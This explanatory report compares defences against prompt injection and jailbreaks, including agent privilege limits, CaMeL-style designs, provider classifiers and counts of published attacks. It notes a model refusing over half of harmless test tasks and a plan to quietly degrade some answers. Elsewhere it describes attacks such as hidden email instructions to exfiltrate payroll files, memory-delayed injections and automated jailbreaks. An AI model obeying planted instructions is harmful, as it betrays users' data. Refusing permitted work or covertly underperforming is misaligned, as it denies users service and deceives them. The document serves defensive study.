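These figures support the claim that tools create work for people with judgement, but less strongly than they appear to. The 89 percent includes anyone who had seen even one mistake, so it doesn't measure how often the tools were wrong. People who have spent years acquiring foundational skills are also unlikely to call them obsolete, and ISC2 sells certifications in those skills. The survey covered AI as an aid to security work in general, whereas the retailer needs someone to secure an AI system. Both jobs, however, require someone who can recognise a confident answer that is wrong.

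### Ways to learn the work

Most of the new courses teach AI to people who already work in security. SANS Institute's *SEC536* lasts three days, includes 15 practical exercises and prepares students for the GIAC AI Penetration Tester exam. Students should already understand web and application security, but experience with AI is optional. *AI-300*, from the security training company OffSec, is meant for experienced professionals. It has 50 to 100 hours of material, costs at least $1,749 and ends with a 24-hour exam in which candidates break into a simulated company that uses AI.

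The choice of qualifications is growing. GIAC, the certification body associated with SANS, promised four devoted to AI by the end of 2026. In April, the training platform Hack The Box launched an exam for people who had taken its course on attacking AI (*Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE*, 2026). Schulhoff's course is a more realistic start for a developer at the retailer with no security background. Over 1,000 people have taken it, including product managers and executives, and it leads to its own certificate.

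These courses concentrate on attacking systems, though *SEC536* pairs each attack with possible defences. Graduate School USA's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance Course*, intended for government agencies, gives more attention to the decisions around a test. It teaches participants to set the test's scope and objectives, and to gather evidence that a system is trustworthy enough to run. This is closer to what the retailer's managers need when they decide whether to launch, although no course can teach them which of their own data would hurt customers most if it leaked.

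### Whether training is too slow

Attacks will continue while people train, and security teams are short of time. Among the SANS Institute's respondents, 60 percent named workload as their greatest barrier to training. But the courses take days or weeks for someone who already knows security, and much of what they teach stays useful when particular attacks go out of date. A person who has learned to ask what the assistant could do if it followed a stranger's instructions does not need retraining each time those instructions are reworded.

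Supporters also reply that AI can make existing experts more productive. In Help Net Security's *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead*, Frederic Bull, security officer at the software company Gremlin, says that his team handled just over nine times as many vulnerabilities as in the previous year with the same number of staff, while the time taken to resolve them fell by about 5 percent. Bull credits language models, but says that experienced engineers were needed to design the system around them. This is one company's account of ordinary software flaws, and the gain may not carry over to attacks on AI, where it is harder to recognise a successful attack and to confirm that a repair has worked.

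The same productivity could reduce the supply of future experts. Bull now looks for people experienced enough to catch AI's wrong answers, and admits that newcomers will find it harder to gain that experience. In ISC2's survey, 56 percent said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff, although 53 percent thought it was creating new kinds of entry-level job. James Lyne, the chief executive of SANS Institute, fears there will be too few senior people later if beginners believe AI will replace them and never learn the foundations.

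Gremlin also started with experienced engineers. The furniture retailer has none, so it would have to hire, train or borrow an expert before AI could make that person nine times as productive.

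## The case for limiting what a deceived system can do

People who favour limiting a system's powers expect that some attack will eventually get past both the filter and the expert. A filter has to recognise a malicious email however the attacker words it, but a program that only lets an assistant send mail to addresses in the company directory doesn't need to interpret the email. It blocks mail to the attacker's address even if the attack is new.

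David C bases this view on an old idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Developers can correct this fault in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. On this view, buyers should be wary of any product whose makers claim it can stop prompt injection, and designers should rely mainly on limits enforced by ordinary code. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the company's files, because the company wouldn't let the stranger search them.

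The general principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Organisations can easily neglect this with agents, because agents often have all the access of the employee they assist. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take. An employee who can open every file and email anyone would usually refuse to send files to a stranger who asked for them, but a deceived agent with the same access might comply.

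### An email assistant, one power at a time

Suppose an employee has an AI assistant that can read mail from anyone, open the company's private files and send mail. A stranger sends the employee a message with a hidden instruction to find the salary spreadsheet and forward it to an outside address.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent have no more than two of three properties within a session (a run that starts with no earlier text in the model's working memory). The three properties, all of which the salary theft needs, are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally.

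If the assistant processes only mail from approved senders, the hidden instruction in the stranger's message won't reach the model unless an approved sender, such as a colleague, forwards it. But the employee loses the assistant's help with enquiries from new customers, which may be what the company wanted it for.

If the assistant instead loses access to private files, including the rest of the inbox, it may still obey the stranger but has no spreadsheet to send. It can answer a question about opening hours, but not one about the price the company quoted in March. Some attacks would still work, including those that need only a message in the employee's name. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants the assistant to email the employee's coworker and ask them to approve a sensitive action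 or ignore an alert.

If the assistant can't send mail, it may find the spreadsheet and draft the message, but the draft stays with the employee. Meta would also accept an assistant that sends only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The employee loses the replies that would have gone out overnight. The developer also has to disable more than sending, because an assistant that can delete mail could hide an urgent warning, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a web image in an answer can carry private data to an attacker as soon as it loads.

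When a task needs all three powers, such as answering a new customer's complaint from the company's records, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. Approval is fairly convenient for email on a desktop computer, because the employee asked for the message and can read it before it is sent. It is much harder through a voice interface. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant reader may miss data encoded in characters that don't print. They also worry that tired people may approve unsafe actions, a weakness that Microsoft's testers exploited.

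Meta's rule has a further weakness when an agent remembers things between sessions. *SPA* (2026) shows that such agents are open to delayed attacks. The email assistant might save a stranger's instruction to its notes on Monday, when it can't send anything, and follow it on Thursday, when it can.

### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

Removing a whole power can limit an assistant more than necessary, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues look for designs that keep it more useful. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six designs gives up some flexibility.

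The strictest design allows the model only to choose from a fixed list of actions, and never shows it the results. In one case study, a furniture retailer's chatbot might respond to a customer with a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads product reviews, an attacker can't influence it by planting instructions in one. A looser design has the agent fix its plan before it reads any data. For example, an assistant told to send today's schedule to the boss first settles on reading the calendar and emailing one address. An attacker who plants an instruction in a calendar invitation then can't add a recipient, but can still alter what the boss receives.

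Other designs isolate the model that reads untrusted text. To find this month's invoices, for example, the system can give each file to a separate model that may only answer yes or no. A malicious file can then cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the others are handled. More generally, a privileged model can plan and use tools without seeing any untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can also write its plan as a computer program, which allows more complicated tasks.

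The sixth design guards against manipulation through the user's own message. The system turns a customer's question about car prices into a database query, then removes the question before the model writes its answer, so a demand for a huge discount can't influence its wording.

### Tracking where data came from

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, built these ideas into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to email Priya the delivery date in the supplier's latest message. The privileged model receives only this request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that fetches the message, extracts the date and sends it to Priya. When the program runs, the quarantined model reads the message and returns the date. If the message also contains an instruction to forward the salary spreadsheet, the spreadsheet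 is not sent, because the program has no step that forwards it.

The attacker can still corrupt the data. If the employee had asked the assistant to write to whatever address the message gave, the attacker could choose the recipient without changing any of the assistant's steps. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and policies use these records to allow or deny each use of a tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as pieces of code that run before the tool is used. A company could write one that blocks the assistant from sending anything derived from the salary spreadsheet to an address outside the payroll team.

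Microsoft's FIDES works on similar principles but lets the planning model decide one step at a time. The software hides untrusted text behind a placeholder. If the planner has to read that text, the software labels the session as untrusted and applies stricter rules to what follows. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) found that FIDES stopped every attack in a standard test when it had appropriate policies. Without policy checks, every planner tested, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks. The labels are therefore useful only if someone has written sensible rules about them.

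### What the designs blocked and what they cost

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle office work, banking, messaging and travel bookings while researchers plant instructions in the text the agents read. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted it for teams of agents in which one delegates work to the others. They gave each model 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks with an attack. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

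| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Attacks succeeding with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

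CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but GPT-4.1 completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Most of the failures occurred because the model had to write its whole program before seeing any data, and couldn't add a step when a result made one necessary. Stronger models did better. Fable 5's overall figures are misleadingly low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 percent with CaMeL.

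As models improve, limits may therefore continue to reduce performance less, but they may also add less security. GPT-5.5's performance fell by 13 percentage points with no measurable security gain, because no attack in the test succeeded against it even without the limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating it as immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large competition.

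All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. One agent handled a stranger's text safely, then included it in an instruction to another agent, which treated the whole instruction as trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by giving outside data its own channel between agents, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell by another 7 points.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with blocking nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while maintaining comparable task performance. Later tests support the claim about attacks better than the claim about performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own rival system completed 59. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it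 also reduced task completion the most on four of the five. The models completed between 76 and 95 percent of the messaging tasks without a defence, and between 19 and 43 percent with CaMeL. These teams had rival designs to promote, but one of CaMeL's creators worked on *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which also found large drops in performance on older models.

Some designs reduce an agent's usefulness much less. Ma and colleagues also used a set of more open-ended tasks, of which an unprotected agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 47 percent. The agent completed 43 percent with ROPE, a defence from the same research group that checks whether sensitive details such as a payee came from the user, but only 7 percent with Progent, which restricts the agent to tools that seem necessary for the request. ROPE was also safer, letting through 3 percent of the attacks that the researchers had adapted to the defences,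 while Progent let through 13 percent.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the model write a plan with branches for everything it might encounter. The agent kept at most 57 percent of leading models' performance on a standard set of computer tasks. Attackers could also exploit the branches. If the plan included closing any cookie notice, a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious site without adding a step to the plan.

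A filter may be the better choice for a low-risk assistant. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time against an undefended agent, 7.5 percent with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5 percent with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks with the filter and only 27.5 percent with CaMeL. A company might accept the filter's higher risk for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but not for one that can access the payroll.

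### Whether new attacks matter less

The best argument for limits is that they don't depend on recognising an attack. Ma and colleagues tested this with a program that rewrote planted instructions over six rounds, using only feedback on whether each version worked. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the original attacks, but the rewritten ones succeeded 28 percent of the time. CaMeL, which limits what a deceived system can do, let through no attacks on banking or messaging tasks with any model, before or after the rewriting. On travel tasks, the highest success rate for attacks was about 5 percent both before and after.

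In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a system for protecting agents that use web browsers under a harsher assumption. Whenever a model had read untrusted text, they let the attacker dictate its output, as though every trick had already worked. They built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and tested five recent models. SPIDES blocked every attack, and the agents completed between 67.1 and 86.1 percent of the tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the protected agent did better than the unprotected one, partly because hiding passwords from the main model avoided some refusals. However, the agents needed an average of 1.84 human approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed an ideal user who never approved anything unsafe.

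Limits also make an attack easier to notice. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine their methods, so a company that logs failed attempts to use a tool may catch an attack early.

The argument is weaker when the user wants the assistant to take instructions from someone else's text. An employee might ask it to do everything on a shared to-do list, where the legitimate tasks and the attacker's look alike. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, without any defence, attacks succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside text, and 43.3 percent when the user had specified everything. Progent and another defence, DRIFT, kept the rate low on requests that left the choice to outside text, often by allowing only tools that read information. That stopped the attacker from changing anything, but it also stopped the assistant from doing the tasks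 on the list.

Limits on actions do even less against jailbreaks whose harm is the text itself. Preventing the retailer's assistant from sending email doesn't stop a visitor from persuading it to explain how to make a weapon. Ordinary code can withhold a known password from an answer, but it can't recognise every dangerous explanation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest confining a customer service chatbot to its subject, but note that a visitor could get past a topic filter by combining a question about furniture with one about something else. Allowing only prepared answers would be safer, but would leave the retailer little reason to pay for a language model.

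### Who draws the boundaries

Someone still has to decide which senders to trust, which files are private and which actions need approval. These decisions require knowledge of the business, but they go out of date more slowly than a list of attacks, because a file such as a salary spreadsheet stays sensitive even when attackers' methods change.

The rules also need exceptions. In a system that tracks sensitive data, everything derived from a confidential document is normally labelled confidential too, so the restrictions spread until they block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, known as label creep, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, by simulating thousands of tasks without a language model. Connecting agents more directly reduced label creep, as did giving only a few of them the sensitive tools, but no arrangement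 reliably prevented it. They conclude that designers need rules for when data can safely lose its label. For example, someone has to decide whether the assistant may tell a visitor a meeting time that appears only in a confidential document.

Supporters reply that a platform's engineers can make many of these decisions once for all their customers. David C notes that better defaults helped make SQL injection rare on websites. Meta suggests that each tool could declare which of the three risky properties it has. If a developer who had never heard of prompt injection connected an inbox, a file store and outgoing mail, the platform could then require approval before the assistant sent anything. Meta presents this only as a possibility, and the platform's engineers still wouldn't know that the retailer's "delivery notes" contain door codes.

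Defaults can also create a risk. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code, which protects users who are unaware of the danger. But it relies on the operators of trusted websites to label untrusted or private content, and treats anything unlabelled as trustworthy and public. If the furniture retailer forgot to label its customer reviews, every visiting agent that trusted the site would also trust what strangers had written there.

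Commercial pressure may also discourage safe defaults. An agent with strict limits may leave tasks unfinished or keep asking for approval, and customers comparing two assistants will probably notice that before they notice which one is safer. Developers have little reason to avoid parameterised queries, by contrast, because a website that uses them can still do almost everything it did before.

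## The case for putting the burden on model providers

People who want model providers to carry the burden think generative AI security should work much as it does for browsers and cloud computing. When a browser maker repairs a security flaw, the new version usually installs itself, and most users never learn about the flaw. Cloud companies guard data centres for customers who couldn't guard one themselves. A few providers train the models that most deployers use, and they can pay for security teams that a furniture retailer can't. They can also learn from an attack on one customer how to protect the rest.

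Holding model providers responsible would achieve little if every model were equally easy to attack, however much its provider had spent on security.

### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its testers try to get past each system's safeguards, as an attacker would, and help the companies fix the weaknesses they find. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covering two years of this work, the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

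However, the effort required varied widely. AISI compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would make the model help with biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system, because a publicly known trick worked. For the second, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak, which took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

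Seven hours is a day's work, so the second system wouldn't keep out a skilled and determined attacker. But it would stop the many people who copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up when it fails. Two tests don't establish a trend, though, and biological misuse is one of the subjects providers defend most heavily. The tests also measured only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could use its answers.

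Elsewhere, protection was uneven. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some systems, while others released at about the same time occupied specialists for many hours. The same model could be hard to break on biological misuse and much easier on other subjects, partly because some providers add a monitoring model that checks for only one kind of request. Systems answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, were broken about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones.

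AISI also examined whether more capable models resist attack better. It took attacks from a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan and compared their average success rate against each model with that model's score on GPQA, a standard test of ability. The relationship was very weak: with an R² of 0.097, differences in ability accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the attacker writes in a language or code that the model can interpret but its weaker monitor can't. The retailer therefore can't ensure security just by choosing the most capable model.

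AISI attributes the differences between companies' defences mainly to the effort and resources they put into building, testing and deploying them. This is a judgement, since AISI gives no spending figures, but the people who made it have attacked the systems themselves. The judgement is good evidence for making providers responsible, because it means weak protection is largely a choice. It is also a reason not to rely on providers' goodwill, since some evidently chose to do much less than others.

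The number of expert hours needed to jailbreak a model may become a less useful measure of how well it is defended. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with a technique like this can use computing time instead of a day of a specialist's work.

### Classifiers, bounties and a quick repair

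Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, protects its most capable public model with several layers of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes them as of the model's launch in June. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

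Before Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic's staff attacked its safeguards, and so did outsiders through a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. alphasignalai reports in *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* that the public bounty alone had attracted about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. But within about two days of the launch, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots of Fable 5 complying with high-risk requests.

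One jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Testing had not prevented the problem, but Anthropic had a fix in place about three weeks after the launch, and no deployer had to write it. The 99 percent figure applies only to that technique, and attackers can look for others.

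Anthropic's more recent claims are carefully limited. In September it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and it reported the same for its next model, Opus 5.5. A less severe jailbreak could still embarrass a retailer.

### Prompt injection in the latest tests

Providers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 includes five sets of prompt injection results from tests under very different conditions. Two extra safeguards are relevant to these results: probes, which inspect the text that a tool returns before the model acts on it, and auto mode, which combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous uses of tools.

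| Test of Fable 5.1 | What the attacker could do | Success without the extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 attempts in 37 scenarios, using attacks that had worked on several models | 1.0% chance of at least one success | Not tested |
| Coding, older attacker | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 attempts in each of the same 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% (probes) |
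| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% (probes) |
| Web browsing | 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, using attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% (auto mode) |

The coding tests were deliberately harsh. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, whereas a real attacker wouldn't know the target so well and would risk discovery by trying 200 times. Even so, probes did little to stop a persistent attacker. They reduced the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes.

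Much of the problem arose because one safeguard weakened another. The cybersecurity classifier flagged many of the coding tasks as suspicious and passed about 64 percent of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the harder test, which was run without probes, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although these may have been easier cases. A classifier meant to prevent one kind of misuse had apparently left the agent more open to prompt injection, and few deployers could have discovered this from outside.

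The perfect score for web browsing also calls for some caution, because the attackers had developed their methods against Opus 4.7 and didn't get to revise them for Fable 5.1 or auto mode. Anthropic had reported a similar result for Opus 5 in July, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the attack success rate was 3.7 percent without auto mode, and that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

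Models have nonetheless improved. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. On the current benchmark, the success rate against Fable 5.1 within ten attempts was 0.7 percent. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so these figures don't give the size of the improvement.

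A score can change even when the model doesn't. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in July and 4.8 percent in September. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results and began requiring outside testers to keep its misuse classifiers switched on. The retailer would need to know about such changes before treating a lower figure in next year's card as progress.

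### Comparing providers

The gap between providers in these tests is large. In the September results, the most robust model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 percent within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0 percent on the July version of the benchmark, ten times that of Opus 5. Sol had barely improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which had a rate of 20.8 percent.

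Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but these figures come from Anthropic's system cards, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to feature them. The test conditions also differed, because Gray Swan tested Claude with its misuse classifiers on and its probes off, but tested rivals through their public services, which may include extra protection. These differences probably don't explain a tenfold gap, but they could easily change the order of models with similar scores.

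Comparing providers by what they publish about themselves is harder. VentureBeat found that only one of three providers had published success rates over repeated attempts, or results with safeguards on and off. When the testing company Promptfoo independently attacked OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded in 4.3 percent of cases at first and in 78.5 percent when the attacker could continue over several messages. OpenAI's own system card had no equivalent figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks and prompt injection in about a page, while Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has roughly nine pages on prompt injection alone. Length is a crude measure of candour, but a non-expert at the retailer can't compare providers on figures that one of them hasn't published.

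### What a provider can't see

A retailer's model provider can train the model not to follow instructions in a product review, but it can't tell which of the retailer's records are sensitive, what the voucher policy allows, or whether a customer asking for a refund ever bought anything.

Cloud companies have the same difficulty. They can protect their disks from theft, but can't tell whether a customer meant to make a folder public. So the company usually secures the machines, and the customer decides who may use what. A similar division for generative AI would make the provider responsible for the model's resistance to attack, the filters around it, the default settings and honest reporting of test results. The deployer would decide which data and tools to connect, write the local rules and limit what the assistant can do if an attacker manipulates it.

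The deployer's share of the burden matters even when the provider does its part well, because attackers can target many deployments of the same model. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt to attack Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. If that rate applied to the emails, about one assistant in the thousand would obey, which might be enough for the attacker. The harm to that assistant's owner would depend heavily on what it could access, such as the payroll.

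A deployer doesn't automatically get every safeguard the provider has built. Anthropic describes probes and auto mode as parts of its own products, such as Claude Code and Cowork. A retailer that builds its own assistant on the bare model can't assume that it has either, so the results without safeguards may be more relevant. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than when developers used the model without a system prompt. The retailer would have to write comparable instructions itself.

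### Protection against a few severe harms

The strongest safeguards deal with requests that a furniture shop rarely receives. Fable's classifiers screen for requests for help with hacking and dangerous biology, but none screens for false refund claims. This is partly a sensible decision to prioritise the worst harms. AISI adds that a subject may be easier to defend when few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. False refund claims may therefore be harder to defend against, since many honest customers ask for refunds.

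Outside those subjects, deployers depend largely on the model's own training, which doesn't improve with every release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent, without Anthropic's usual safeguards. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the following release, thezvi noticed some slippage in the results for harmful requests, although most scores remained very high.

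Central filters also impose one company's caution on everyone who uses its models. Just after Fable 5 launched, the question "What is protein?" caused a classifier to switch the conversation to a weaker model, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports. Anthropic soon corrected that case, but a company selling biology lessons could have lost part of its service in the meantime, even if it had changed none of its own code. Anthropic had also planned to reduce the quality of some answers about building advanced language models without telling users, but it abandoned the secrecy within days after researchers protested.

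The filters have since become less intrusive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with reductions of about 60 percent for cybersecurity and 40 percent for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Most biology research is still off limits in Fable. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, but must pass Anthropic's checks first.

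### Open-weight models

A retailer might prefer an open-weight model because it can run the model on its own machines and keep customers' data there, but it would then lose most of the help a provider can give. AISI points out that the original developer can't repair copies that other people run, and that anyone with a copy can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring.

Removing refusals is mainly a danger to the public, since the retailer has no reason to do it and a visitor to its website can't. The retailer's own problem is that nobody else watches its traffic for new attacks or installs a better classifier overnight. It has to add filters and move to newer versions itself, while attackers can practise on their own identical copy of the model. The model may still resist ordinary jailbreaks quite well. In Fang and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded less often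 on average against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B than against the company's closed GPT-5.1.

Developers can build some protection into an open-weight model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well on models of proteins and left their other abilities largely intact, but that further training might undo it. Even if it worked completely, it would only remove dangerous knowledge, and the model could still follow instructions that an attacker had planted in text it reads, such as a product review.

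Open-weight models also limit how long providers' safeguards can keep a dangerous ability from spreading. In tests of cybersecurity skills, AISI found that leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. It argues that strong safeguards on the best models are still worthwhile because they create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available. This buffer benefits society in general more than the retailer.

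### What deployers without experts still gain

Supporters of provider responsibility can agree that deployers have work to do but argue that many won't do it. For the retailer, a safeguard that is on by default is more useful than a better one that someone has to find, understand and switch on. Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so developers get it without having to choose it. Providers could do the same for businesses that build their own assistants, for example by including probes unless the customer turns them off.

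Having the provider fix flaws centrally helps in the same way. A retailer using Fable 5 in June would have received the new classifier without knowing about the jailbreak or hiring someone to fix it. However, it would have needed another model for its assistant until Anthropic brought Fable 5 back.

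## How fast new attack methods appear and how many are new

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June blocked one jailbreak technique. How long such a repair lasts depends on how soon attackers find another technique and how closely it resembles the last one. This affects the four views differently. Toolmakers can keep a scanner current if new attacks are mostly variations on familiar ones. People who favour training expect enough unfamiliar attacks that somebody will always have to think about them. The question matters less to supporters of limits on a system's powers, because their controls don't need to recognise an attack. Providers can repair a model centrally as often as necessary, but each unfamiliar attack exposes all their customers at once until the repair is ready.

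### Four answers to "how many attacks?"

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, presents an unusually large count of published attacks. It draws on 932 research papers from a database that the testing company Promptfoo maintains, covering early 2023 to 10 April 2026. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list every specific attack on a model in use that each paper described, and to note whether the paper introduced the attack or cited it from earlier work. They left out attacks on the training process.

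The papers mention attacks 6,366 times. Many mentions concern the same attack, so the team merged alternative spellings, abbreviations and aliases, which left 2,521 distinct groups. At most 1,133 of these were new, meaning that a paper in the collection introduced them. The team also sorted the groups by how they work into 401 types, some of which are methods for generating attacks. A company selling a scanner could accurately cite any of these four numbers as the size of the problem, depending on what it counts.

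Researchers' use of several names for the same attack inflates the larger totals. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from 2023, uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a forbidden request. It appears in 376 of the papers under 29 names, so counting each name separately would have turned it into 29 attacks. AutoDAN, a program that writes jailbreaks automatically, has 11 names in 259 papers.

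The smallest total has the opposite fault because it groups different techniques into types. Sixty of the types each contain ten or more techniques, and the largest, which covers images altered to mislead a model, contains 126. A defence that stopped one of these 126 techniques might not stop the others.

The figure of 1,133 relies on researchers' own accounts of what they invented. Iyer and colleagues compared these accounts with one another, examined 76 conflicting or suspicious cases by hand and corrected 33 of them. But this comparison can miss an attack wrongly presented as new if only one paper describes it. Researchers also have a reason to claim novelty, because papers that introduce something are easier to publish. The true number is therefore probably well below 1,133.

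The team's human checks support the broad patterns more than the exact totals. Reviewers accepted 92 percent of 200 sampled classifications. But when two experts independently classified 115 attacks, they chose the same type for only 70 percent, rising to 86 percent when the team grouped the types into 24 broader categories. An expert also searched 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks, of which Gemini had listed 76. All nine that Gemini missed were lesser-known, so the method may undercount the attacks most relevant to measuring novelty.

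The database contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers cited in an independent survey. The techniques from the other 18 still appeared among the attack types, because papers in the database cited them. The missing papers therefore probably distort the number of new attacks more than the number of types.

### The pace since 2023

Iyer and colleagues also break the figures down by half-year. The last column of this table is their number of new attacks divided by their number of papers.

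| Half-year | Papers describing attacks | Attack mentions | Mentions claimed as new | Share claimed as new | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% | 3.7 |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
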